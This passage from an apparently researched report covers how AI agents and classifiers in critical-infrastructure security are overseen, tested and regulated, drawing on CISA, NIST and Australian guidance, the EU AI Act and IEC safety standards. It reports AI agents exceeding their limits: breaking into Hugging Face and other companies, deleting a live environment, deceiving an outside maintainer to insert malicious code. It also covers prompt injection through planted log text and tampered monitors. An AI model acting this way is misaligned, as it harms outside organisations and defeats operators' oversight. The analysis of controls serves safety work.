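Some outside experts were more worried about the precedent Astra sets by using looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers of a network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that they fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. An operator who oversees a model by reading its written reasoning could lose that ability when the supplier replaces the model.

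### Decisions due in seconds

Some explanations take too long to produce. LEMNA took an average of 690 seconds per app to explain the network that reads raw Android instructions, and about an hour for the largest app. At that average, explaining 1,000 apps one after another on the same server would take eight days. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists delays during live investigations among the main barriers to using explanations, along with poor integration with analysts' tools and formats that don't match the concepts analysts work with.

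People need time to read an explanation, however fast the software is. At 240 words a minute, a person needs 30 seconds to read a 120-word explanation, and longer to check it. If malware is encrypting files and a machine must be taken off the network within five seconds, the explanation can't affect the decision. If a security operations centre receives 20,000 alerts a day, reading a 120-word explanation for each would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

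For such decisions, the operator has to set limits on the system in advance and rely on a guard or conventional automation to enforce them. People can study the explanation afterwards. Slower work leaves more time for explanations. The three heaviest users of the university's agent typically closed a ticket in 8 to 21 minutes, including interruptions, which is long enough to examine a few screenshots.

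### Rudin and London on accuracy and explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would be the same model, so a separate explanation must sometimes differ from it. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of well-defined features.

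Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses medicine to argue that validated accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone understood how. On this view, requiring explanations could deprive people of a better system without making them safer. His argument gives little support to the common remedy of attaching an explanation to an opaque model and treating that explanation as proof that the model is sound.

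For a malware classifier, London's argument is stronger, because developers can measure accuracy on large numbers of files. But choosing a readable model may reduce accuracy only modestly. On the drone data, Nguyen and colleagues measured 77.5% accuracy for a single decision tree and 81.1% for XGBoost, which combines many trees, so the single tree made about 36 more errors per 1,000 cases. It also beat a neural network, which scored 74.5%. However, a tree is interpretable only if it is short, and shortening it may reduce accuracy further. When a classifier reads raw bytes, even a short rule may mean nothing to an analyst.

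London's argument also depends on the trial resembling later use. That assumption is less safe for malware detectors than for drugs, because malware writers study detectors to find ways around them. A buyer who chooses the more accurate opaque model therefore needs repeated tests on new and deliberately altered files.

London's argument is harder to apply to a grid controller, because the conditions in which a failure would do most damage are too rare for tests to cover well. Engineers can work out what a readable rule would do in conditions that have never occurred, which supports Rudin's position. However, a rule simple enough to read may not cope with thousands of interacting lines. A reasonable compromise is to let an opaque model propose actions and have an interpretable guard check them. When an operator has time to choose between plans, a forecast of the load on each line may be more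 useful than the model's reasons for suggesting the plans, because the operator can check the forecast against a conventional simulation.

Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes applies best to incident investigation. An investigator cannot learn from an average accuracy of 99% why a system failed on a particular night. With an interpretable model, the stored input and the correct software version, the investigator can trace the calculation to the exact cause of the failure.

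An LLM agent has no readable equivalent, but an investigator can still test a suspected cause by changing one thing at a time. If they replay an alert 100 times with the suspicious log text and 100 times without it, and the agent wrongly closes the alert 60 times with the text and five times without, that is strong evidence that the text affects the verdict, whatever the agent's written reasoning contains. It would not prove that the text caused the original error, since the agent sometimes makes the same mistake without it.

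## What official guidance and the EU AI Act require

Governments now ask operators for the records that investigators need, along with testing, human oversight and a fallback. Most of what they have published is advice, and of the five main texts, only the EU AI Act creates legal duties. Its duties for high-risk infrastructure systems do not start until December 2027.

| Text | Issued by | Main audience | Legal force |
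|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for AI in operational technology, December 2025 | CISA and eight partner agencies | Infrastructure owners and operators | Voluntary |
| Concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile, April 2026 | NIST | Operators and their suppliers | None; a plan for later guidance |
| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Anyone who builds, sells or runs agents | Advice only |
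| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation, October 2026 | NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Union | Providers (suppliers) and deployers (users) of AI systems | Binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules |

US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", under an order President Trump issued on 29 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI system" may be an ordinary forecasting model.

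### The principles for operational technology

The firmest advice from the nine agencies, including CISA, is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning covers an LLM that decides whether to open a relief valve, but not one that drafts a maintenance report.

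The agencies' position is less clear when an LLM recommends opening the valve and a person makes the final decision. In the explanation experiments, people often gave up a correct judgement when the AI disagreed, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the person's formal authority to decide.

For other kinds of AI, the agencies tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when outputs no longer meet performance and safety requirements. They don't suggest values for these thresholds. If a plant adopted the rule "return to conventional control if the forecast is off by more than 5% three times in a row", an auditor could check that the rule exists and that the switch works, but the principles wouldn't help the auditor judge whether 5% is the right figure.

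The agencies do include numbers in a fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures. The AI should give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. But the example sets no number for false alarms, which wear operators down, and says only that they should be "rare". A supplier could call one false alarm in 1,000 readings rare, but with a reading every minute that would mean about ten a week.

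On predictability, CISA and its partners consider it vital for operators to know the states in which an AI system can fail. They want operators to know the expected rates of false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positive rate with how often real faults occur. They recommend testing the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems, including real hardware, before using it in the live plant.

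Their advice on transparency is strongest where it concerns suppliers. Buyers should negotiate contracts that require vendors to describe the AI features in a product, disclose where the models are hosted and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should also control whether AI features are on or off. Buyers can check these terms by reading the contract and testing the on/off control.

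The agencies give weaker support to explanations. They advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions and to explore interpretable models where possible, but concede that it is "an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for OT environments". Buying an explanation tool is therefore poor evidence that a plant has followed the advice. They add that current international AI standards mostly concern IT, and that AI systems may not meet the functional-safety standards that plants already apply.

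### The guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Until then, they advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The agencies take this position because tests of agents are still poor. Small changes in wording can alter the results, which also vary between scenarios, and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A supplier who accepts this assessment cannot honestly promise predictable behaviour, so the guidance concentrates on limiting the damage an unpredictable agent can do.

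Many of the recommended limits are specific enough to test:

- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in it.
- A person approves costly actions such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records.
- Requests to delete logs go into quarantine until someone has reviewed them, and agents work in areas from which they cannot write to the logs.
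- In uncertain situations, the agent stops and refers the matter to a person.

A tester could ask an agent 100 times to delete a log and count how often it did so without approval. The count should be zero, whatever the model's reasoning. "Uncertain situations" are harder to test, because the agent may be confident and wrong.

Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with what is known about failures. The agencies recommend having redundant agents validate one another's outputs and using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy. They do not require the second agent to run on a different model, so both could make the same mistake (a common-cause failure). They also recommend interpretability tools to reveal the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, although five months earlier all six agencies had endorsed the OT principles, which include doubts about whether such tools are good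 enough.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They leave organisations to classify each action by its likely impact and how easily it can be reversed, so two operators could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about isolating a computer. The directorate's July 2026 advice leaves the same choice to operators.

### NIST's unfinished profile

A NIST concept note by Sheh and Stanley is more permissive. It allows for autonomous incident-response agents, provided their guardrails have passed testing and verification. Two other US agencies, CISA and the NSA, signed the low-risk advice within about a month of NIST's note. The two positions are compatible only if some kinds of incident response count as low-risk, and neither text specifies which kinds do.

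Sheh and Stanley write that critical infrastructure needs deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always gives the same result. A system degrades gracefully if it loses functions gradually, and it is fail-safe if a failure leaves the plant in a safe condition. Deterministic behaviour would be difficult for an LLM agent to achieve, because its verdicts can vary between runs.

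The planned profile is supposed to contain "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", but the concept note sets no measures. NIST does not seem to have published a draft by early November 2026. Its *Concept Note* web page, last updated on 7 April, offers only the note and a community of interest to join. Its *News & Updates* list of cybersecurity and privacy publications shows no draft between 27 July and 4 November, though NIST could have announced one elsewhere.

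A separate NIST project covers cybersecurity more directly. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a December 2025 draft on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The draft gives each cybersecurity outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of these areas. These priorities help an organisation decide what to do first, but they don't define how well a detector or agent must perform.

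### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing agents. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this is one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for keeping the agent within its task or under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

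A control incident is one in which an AI system causes the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat actions caused by prompt injection, or by a backdoor planted in the model, as instructed. The table below applies the definition to some of the cases already described, and the answers are inferences from its wording.

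| Case | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | The instructions limited them to a specified flaw, and nobody told them to attack the company |
| An agent in the UK test tries to add malicious code to a public project | Probably | The rules on internet use were incomplete, but deceiving an outside maintainer broke an implicit limit |
| A malicious insider asks a patching agent to delete firewall logs | No | An attacker gave the instruction |
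| Text planted in a log leads an agent to close an alert | No | Prompt injection counts as an instruction |
| Kiro deletes a live environment at Amazon | Unclear | Engineers let it act without intervention, so the answer depends on whether the deletion broke an implicit limit |

The definition depends on the cause of an event, which an opaque system can obscure. If an agent wrongly closes an alert after reading a log that contained suspicious text, the operator may never learn whether the text caused the error. The definition also sets no threshold for "significant", so two laboratories could see the same behaviour and report different numbers of incidents, which would make their totals hard to compare.

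The agencies tell laboratories to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations, to restrict network access to a strict list of permitted destinations, and to start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk. They also recommend canaries, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it should not be. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that laboratories should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or has been tampered with.

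After an incident, investigators should check key facts with people and with models from a different family than the one involved. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not include a check by models from a different family. Laboratories should also pause similar agents and revoke any credentials an agent obtained. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop had also raised the problem that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services.

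Before agents resume work, the laboratory should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. This is the most measurable practice because the check can give a clear pass or fail, for example by replaying the recorded sequence of actions. An agent's behaviour is difficult to reproduce, but a replay uses fixed actions and tests only the controls. Such a replay might have exposed the remaining gap in OpenAI's shared service before the company resumed testing in July. However, a control that stops the recorded sequence may still miss a different one.

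### Outside organisations that agents attacked

The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the NIST practices neglect the organisations agents have harmed. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the agent's actions reached an outside party. None of these outside organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the NIST document's main audience.

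The criticism is partly right. Under the practices, laboratories should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the practices offer victims little help in detecting an agent, preserving evidence or removing what it left behind. Because the practices are voluntary, they also give victims no right to be notified.

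Late notice of a breach can make evidence unrecoverable. The Mitiga executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Under that limit, OpenAI's notice would have left six days to save the relevant records, and a company that waited for Google's confirmation would have lost them about a month before it came.

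He also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its control software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Records of their use are valuable because the system that receives a request creates them, so the agent cannot easily rewrite them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to improve their monitoring, but both gaps are real for a power company that buys an agent and doesn't train it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, which may fill some of these gaps.

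These practices are voluntary, but an article in the National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will use them as a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. That possibility gives a laboratory a reason to record why it departed from a practice.

### When EU law treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by area. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system used by a power company is outside point 2 unless it serves as a safety component.

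Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as those that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the system can function without. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud-computing centres.

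Recital 55 also excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes", which seems to take most intrusion detectors, malware classifiers and alert-handling agents out of point 2. But the exclusion appears only in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law and cannot override its articles. Article 3(14) contains no such exception.

Article 6(3) also exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The supplier makes this judgement and must document it before selling the system. An AI that sorts old maintenance records might qualify, but one that changes a valve setting almost certainly would not.

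### What Articles 12 to 15 require

For a high-risk system, these four articles turn transparency, oversight and robustness into legal duties. Most of their key terms are matters of degree.

| Article | What the supplier must provide | What an auditor can check | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: record-keeping | Automatic logs of events relevant to risks and to monitoring | Whether the logs are enough to reconstruct a test event | Which details to record in infrastructure |
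| 13: transparency | Output that users can interpret, and instructions that give the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | Whether the instructions contain each item | How much transparency is "sufficient" |
| 14: human oversight | Means for people to monitor, override and safely stop the system | Whether the stop control works | How quickly it must work, and how many errors people must catch |
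| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Appropriate" performance that lasts throughout the system's life, and resistance to faults and attacks | Whether measured accuracy matches the declared figure | What level is appropriate |

The Act does not ban opaque models. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain an output, so a supplier can sell a system that has none if users can still interpret its output. A pressure forecast with an error range might meet that condition even if nobody can explain how the model produced it.

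Article 15 requires systems to perform "consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over time, but it does not clearly require them to make the same decision when the same case is run again. An LLM that classified 95% of alerts correctly every month could arguably comply, even if it got a different 5% wrong on each run. The article is more precise about attacks, naming poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

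Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical standard. Suppliers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance to suit its purpose. This prevents them from choosing a flattering threshold after testing. But they still choose the threshold themselves, and for critical infrastructure systems, Article 43 lets them assess their own compliance without an outside certification body.

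The operator also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Logs kept that long would still have existed when OpenAI's and Google's delayed notices arrived. But the duty covers only the logs of a high-risk AI system, and a company attacked by someone else's agent may not be running one.

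### Reporting incidents and explaining decisions

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occur. The deadline is usually 15 days after the supplier, or in some cases the operator, becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Suppliers can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

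The word "irreversible" could exclude many serious disruptions. If an AI controller cut off a city's electricity for 13 hours before engineers restored it, one could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible. The supplier would still have to report the incident if it seriously harmed someone's health, property or the environment, but would have more than two days to do so.

Reporting also depends on establishing a link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A supplier with poor records might take longer to find that link. The Act limits this delay with a deadline that runs from when the supplier becomes aware of the incident. Until the supplier has informed the authorities, it also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, because a hurried repair might destroy evidence.

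Article 86 of the Act lets people ask for an explanation when someone relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them, but it exempts the infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. A household therefore could not use Article 86 to find out why an AI system shut off its water. This may be sensible for a controller that balances a whole network, since the controller makes no decision about a particular household. The exemption is harder to defend when an operator must choose which districts lose supply first.

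### The December 2027 date and the missing detail

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. The articles described here are from the Act as adopted in 2024, so anyone applying them in 2027 will need the amended text.

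Under Article 111, a system already in service when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A privately owned plant that installed a controller in 2026 might therefore run it for 15 years without meeting Articles 12 to 15. Retraining the model might count as a significant design change, in which case the controller would have to meet those articles, which could be expensive.

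The Act left much of the detail to guidelines and technical standards, and both were late. The European Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents was also late, appearing in September 2025. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited the lack of standards as a main reason.

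Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Following a draft standard, or an international one that the Commission has not listed, does not create that presumption. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which standard it followed and check that the Official Journal lists it.

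### Example: an AI that controls water pressure

Suppose a European water company buys an AI controller that sets pump speeds to keep the pressure in a main at about 5 bar. The pipe can withstand 8 bar. If the supplier intends the controller to prevent dangerous surges, it performs a safety function and is very probably high-risk under the EU AI Act.

The answer is less certain if a separate relief valve prevents surges and the AI only saves energy. The supplier could cite Recital 55, which describes safety components as things the system can function without. The pumps need some kind of controller, so the AI controller seems not to fit that description. However, the second half of Article 3(14) suggests that it is a safety component if its failure could still endanger people or property. The supplier's case would be much stronger if tests showed that the relief valve could handle every setting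 the AI might choose.

Assume that the controller is high-risk. The supplier must define test thresholds, declare its accuracy, build in logs and provide a way to stop it safely. Suppose the declared accuracy is an average error of 0.054 bar. That sounds excellent, but the following errors would produce it:

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 4 ≈ 0.054 bar

In 99.9% of minutes, the pressure is off by 0.05 bar. In the remaining 0.1%, about a minute and a half each day, it is 4 bar too high, which puts 9 bar into a pipe built for 8. The supplier would have declared the system's accuracy, as Article 15 requires, and the figure, an average error, would be true. The company could object that an average error is not an appropriate metric for a safety component, but the Act does not name a better one.

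If the pipe burst and the flood seriously damaged property, the supplier would have up to 15 days to report it. The company would need to keep its logs for at least six months, and inspectors could compare the logs with the supplier's instructions.

### Example: an AI that isolates infected computers

The same company also buys an AI that disconnects computers when they show signs of malware. Because its only purpose is cybersecurity, it is not a safety component under Recital 55. The supplier therefore does not have to meet Articles 12 to 15 or report failures under Article 73.

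One night, the AI mistakes a control-room computer for an infected one and disconnects it. Operators can no longer see the pressure or slow the pumps from their screens. A valve closes elsewhere in the network, and the rising pressure bursts the main. The flood is the same as in the first example, but the Act may treat the two AI systems differently because it classifies them largely by intended purpose.

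A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that security tools need frequent updates, and a long compliance process for each update could leave a plant exposed to new attacks. Most of these tools also protect data or office computers and have no direct physical effect. The argument is weaker for a tool that is allowed to disconnect control equipment, because its errors can affect the plant as directly as a controller's.

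The legal position is also less secure than Recital 55 suggests. A court could find that this tool meets the second half of Article 3(14) because its failure endangers people and property, and that a recital cannot override that definition. Recital 55 also covers only components intended "solely" for cybersecurity. If the supplier advertised the tool as a way to block dangerous pump commands whatever their cause, including an operator's mistake, it would have a safety purpose as well as a security one.

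Many water companies must still comply with the NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for essential services. They must manage their cyber risks and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. But these duties fall on the water company, which might know little about why the AI disconnected the computer. It could get this information by writing equivalents of Articles 12 and 13 into the purchase contract. It could also require a person's approval before the tool disconnects a control-room computer, which would have prevented this flood regardless of how the law classifies the tool.

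## What a deployment standard would need to specify

A deployment standard would have to specify how often a water company's AI may fail, which neither the official guidance nor the EU AI Act does. Each of its requirements would need a quantity to measure, a way to test it and a consequence if the system fails. Engineers already write safety requirements in this form. In an example from IEC (2022), the international body for electrical standards, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and this protection must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Inspectors can time the valve and calculate the factor from records of how often such parts fail.

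### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The general standard for it is IEC 61508, which has separate versions for process plants, machinery and nuclear power. It covers safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, and grades each one at a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these ranges for functions that act only when something goes wrong:

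| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

If a machine would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection, a safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower that to about once in 800 years. For functions that work continuously, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, and 10⁻⁷ per hour is the boundary between safety integrity levels 2 and 3. A level applies to a whole safety function, including its sensors and valves, so a supplier cannot claim one for an AI model alone.

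IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, software or maintenance. An AI model's errors are mostly systematic, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, in which the main cause was a poor specification in 44% and a change made after the system entered service in 20%. The sample is small and the study was not about AI, but the results are a good reason to define the operating domain carefully and to retest after every change.

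### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by how a safety system uses it and by how far engineers can assure it. The examples in the right-hand column below are inferences.

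| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at a water company |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Decides when to open a relief valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Checks a pressure sensor for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use it only while developing the safety system | Drafts shutdown code or tests for it |
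| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Sets pump speeds, and so affects how often the relief valve must open |
| D | Outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it | Plans maintenance from copied data |

Technology also falls into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A simple formula with hand-chosen parameters can be class I, while a deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III.

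Together, the two scales leave little room for opaque models in safety systems. A class III model has no accepted route to approval at levels A to C. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class, because the safety function works without the AI. Level D is also the only level where the model may keep learning in service.

An operator therefore has a strong incentive to claim level D, so the claim needs checking. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns this level to an AI that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread. The forecasts help operators understand the danger, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI. But if misleading forecasts led operators to respond badly to small leaks, the shutdown might have to act more often. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect, a change in the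 demands on a safety system, as its example of level C.

### Where the standards stood in November 2026

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards institute DIN, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period for a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a record from the Serbian standards institute ISS. In October, the hydrogen researchers still described the specification as under development.

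IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is also under revision. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* still listed it as in development after that. Before the vote, The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gave early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II software only together with TS 22440. For class III, engineers could apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs the model but not to the model itself. The final wording may differ. If the third edition comes out before TS 22440 is ready, engineers who want to use class II technology will have to wait for the additional requirements or write their own.

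Two other changes are relevant to AI. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures, and its *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what used to work. But even when it is finished, the new edition will not be a complete standard for an AI that defends a network, because it leaves most protection against deliberate attack to other standards and requires only that engineers consider attacks when they analyse hazards.

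### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The upper bound on p is therefore the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

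If an agent makes n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. To show at this confidence level that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 decisions without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 decisions in total.

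The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 3/10⁻⁷ hours of testing, which is 30 million hours or 3,400 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would in theory reduce this to 3.4 years, but the copies would share every weakness of the model, and the supplier would probably replace the model before the test ended. For a conventional shutdown system, engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the rates of its parts and check the design, but an opaque model makes this analysis very difficult.

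The 3/n rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble real ones. Three thousand variations on one attack are closer to a single trial. In the agent test by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, nearly all the attack alerts came from one kind of web scanning.

A guard allows a stronger claim with far less testing. Suppose an agent makes no harmful proposals in 3,000 test decisions, and the guard blocks all 3,000 harmful proposals in a separate test. These results suggest that the agent makes a harmful proposal less than once in 1,000 decisions and that the guard lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those, so harmful actions occur less than once in a million decisions. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in both together is at least 90%. Testing the combined rate directly would take 3 million decisions. The combined bound holds only if the proposals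 used to test the guard resemble those the agent would really make.

### When two systems share a weakness

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of each detector's failures have a shared cause, the figure is much higher:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%

That is eleven times the figure for detectors that fail independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 0.10%.

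Engineers call the shared fraction β. In an example from the 61508 Association, β is 10% for two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. The pair fails on about 1 in 950 demands. According to the example's formula, shared failures account for about 90% of that risk, although they are a tenth of each valve's failures.

The fraction of failures that redundant systems share, β, can be larger for AI. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, 29% of the attack alerts missed by the best standard design were also missed by all four others, which used the same model. Using a different model may not be enough to prevent shared failures because, according to TR 5469, adversarial examples tend to work across model architectures. An attacker can therefore look for an input that defeats both systems, so a β measured on ordinary cases will be too low.

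TR 5469 recommends varying the development teams, training data, sensors, hardware and type of AI between the two systems. A supplier can list such differences without showing that they help, so a standard should require testers to run both systems on the same cases and count how often both fail. To show that joint failures occur in less than 0.1% of cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without one.

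### The list of requirements

The table lists 11 requirements. The pass marks depend on what the AI can damage, so they belong in the specification for each use.

| Requirement | Quantity | Test | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Share of out-of-range inputs that trigger the fallback | Feed in inputs beyond each stated limit | Use it only as an adviser |
| Error rate weighted by harm | Expected harm per 1,000 decisions | Score realistic cases, with extra cases of the most harmful kinds | Withdraw authority for the actions concerned |
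| Consistency | Share of cases with the same decision in every run | Run each stored case ten times | Send unstable types of case to a person |
| Robustness | Error rate under each named fault, and attackers' success rate | Introduce the faults, and let testers who know the design attack it | Repair and retest, or narrow the domain |
| Ability to abstain | Shares of unfamiliar and of routine cases passed to a person | Mix unfamiliar cases with routine ones | Use it only as an adviser |
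| Retesting after changes | Number of untested changes in service (zero) | Compare the live version with the tested one | Restore the tested version |
| Records | Share of decisions an outsider can reconstruct | Pick past decisions at random and reconstruct them | Suspend independent action |
| Explanations | Change in people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong | Compare people who have the explanations with people who don't | Don't count explanations as a safeguard |
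| Limits on authority | Number of forbidden actions that succeed | Try to make the system exceed its limits | Revoke its credentials |
| Guard, fallback and takeover | Share of unsafe proposals blocked, and minutes to regain control | Send unsafe proposals to the guard, and hold timed drills | Remove the action from the permitted list |
| Incident reporting | Hours from discovery to report | Stage an incident | Suspend use until reporting works |

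*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests three measures for agents: how often the agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. These could serve as evidence in a functional-safety analysis, although the framework is not a safety standard.

A deployment standard would need to weight errors by the harm they do. Expected harm is the rate of each kind of error multiplied by the harm one such error does, added up over all kinds. Suppose wrongly isolating an office laptop does 1 unit of harm and wrongly isolating a control-room computer does 1,000. In 10,000 decisions, one agent wrongly isolates 100 laptops, which does 100 units of harm. Another wrongly isolates ten laptops and one control-room computer, which does 1,010. The second agent does about ten times the harm despite making far fewer errors.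 The operator should set the weights, because a supplier could choose ones that make its product look better.

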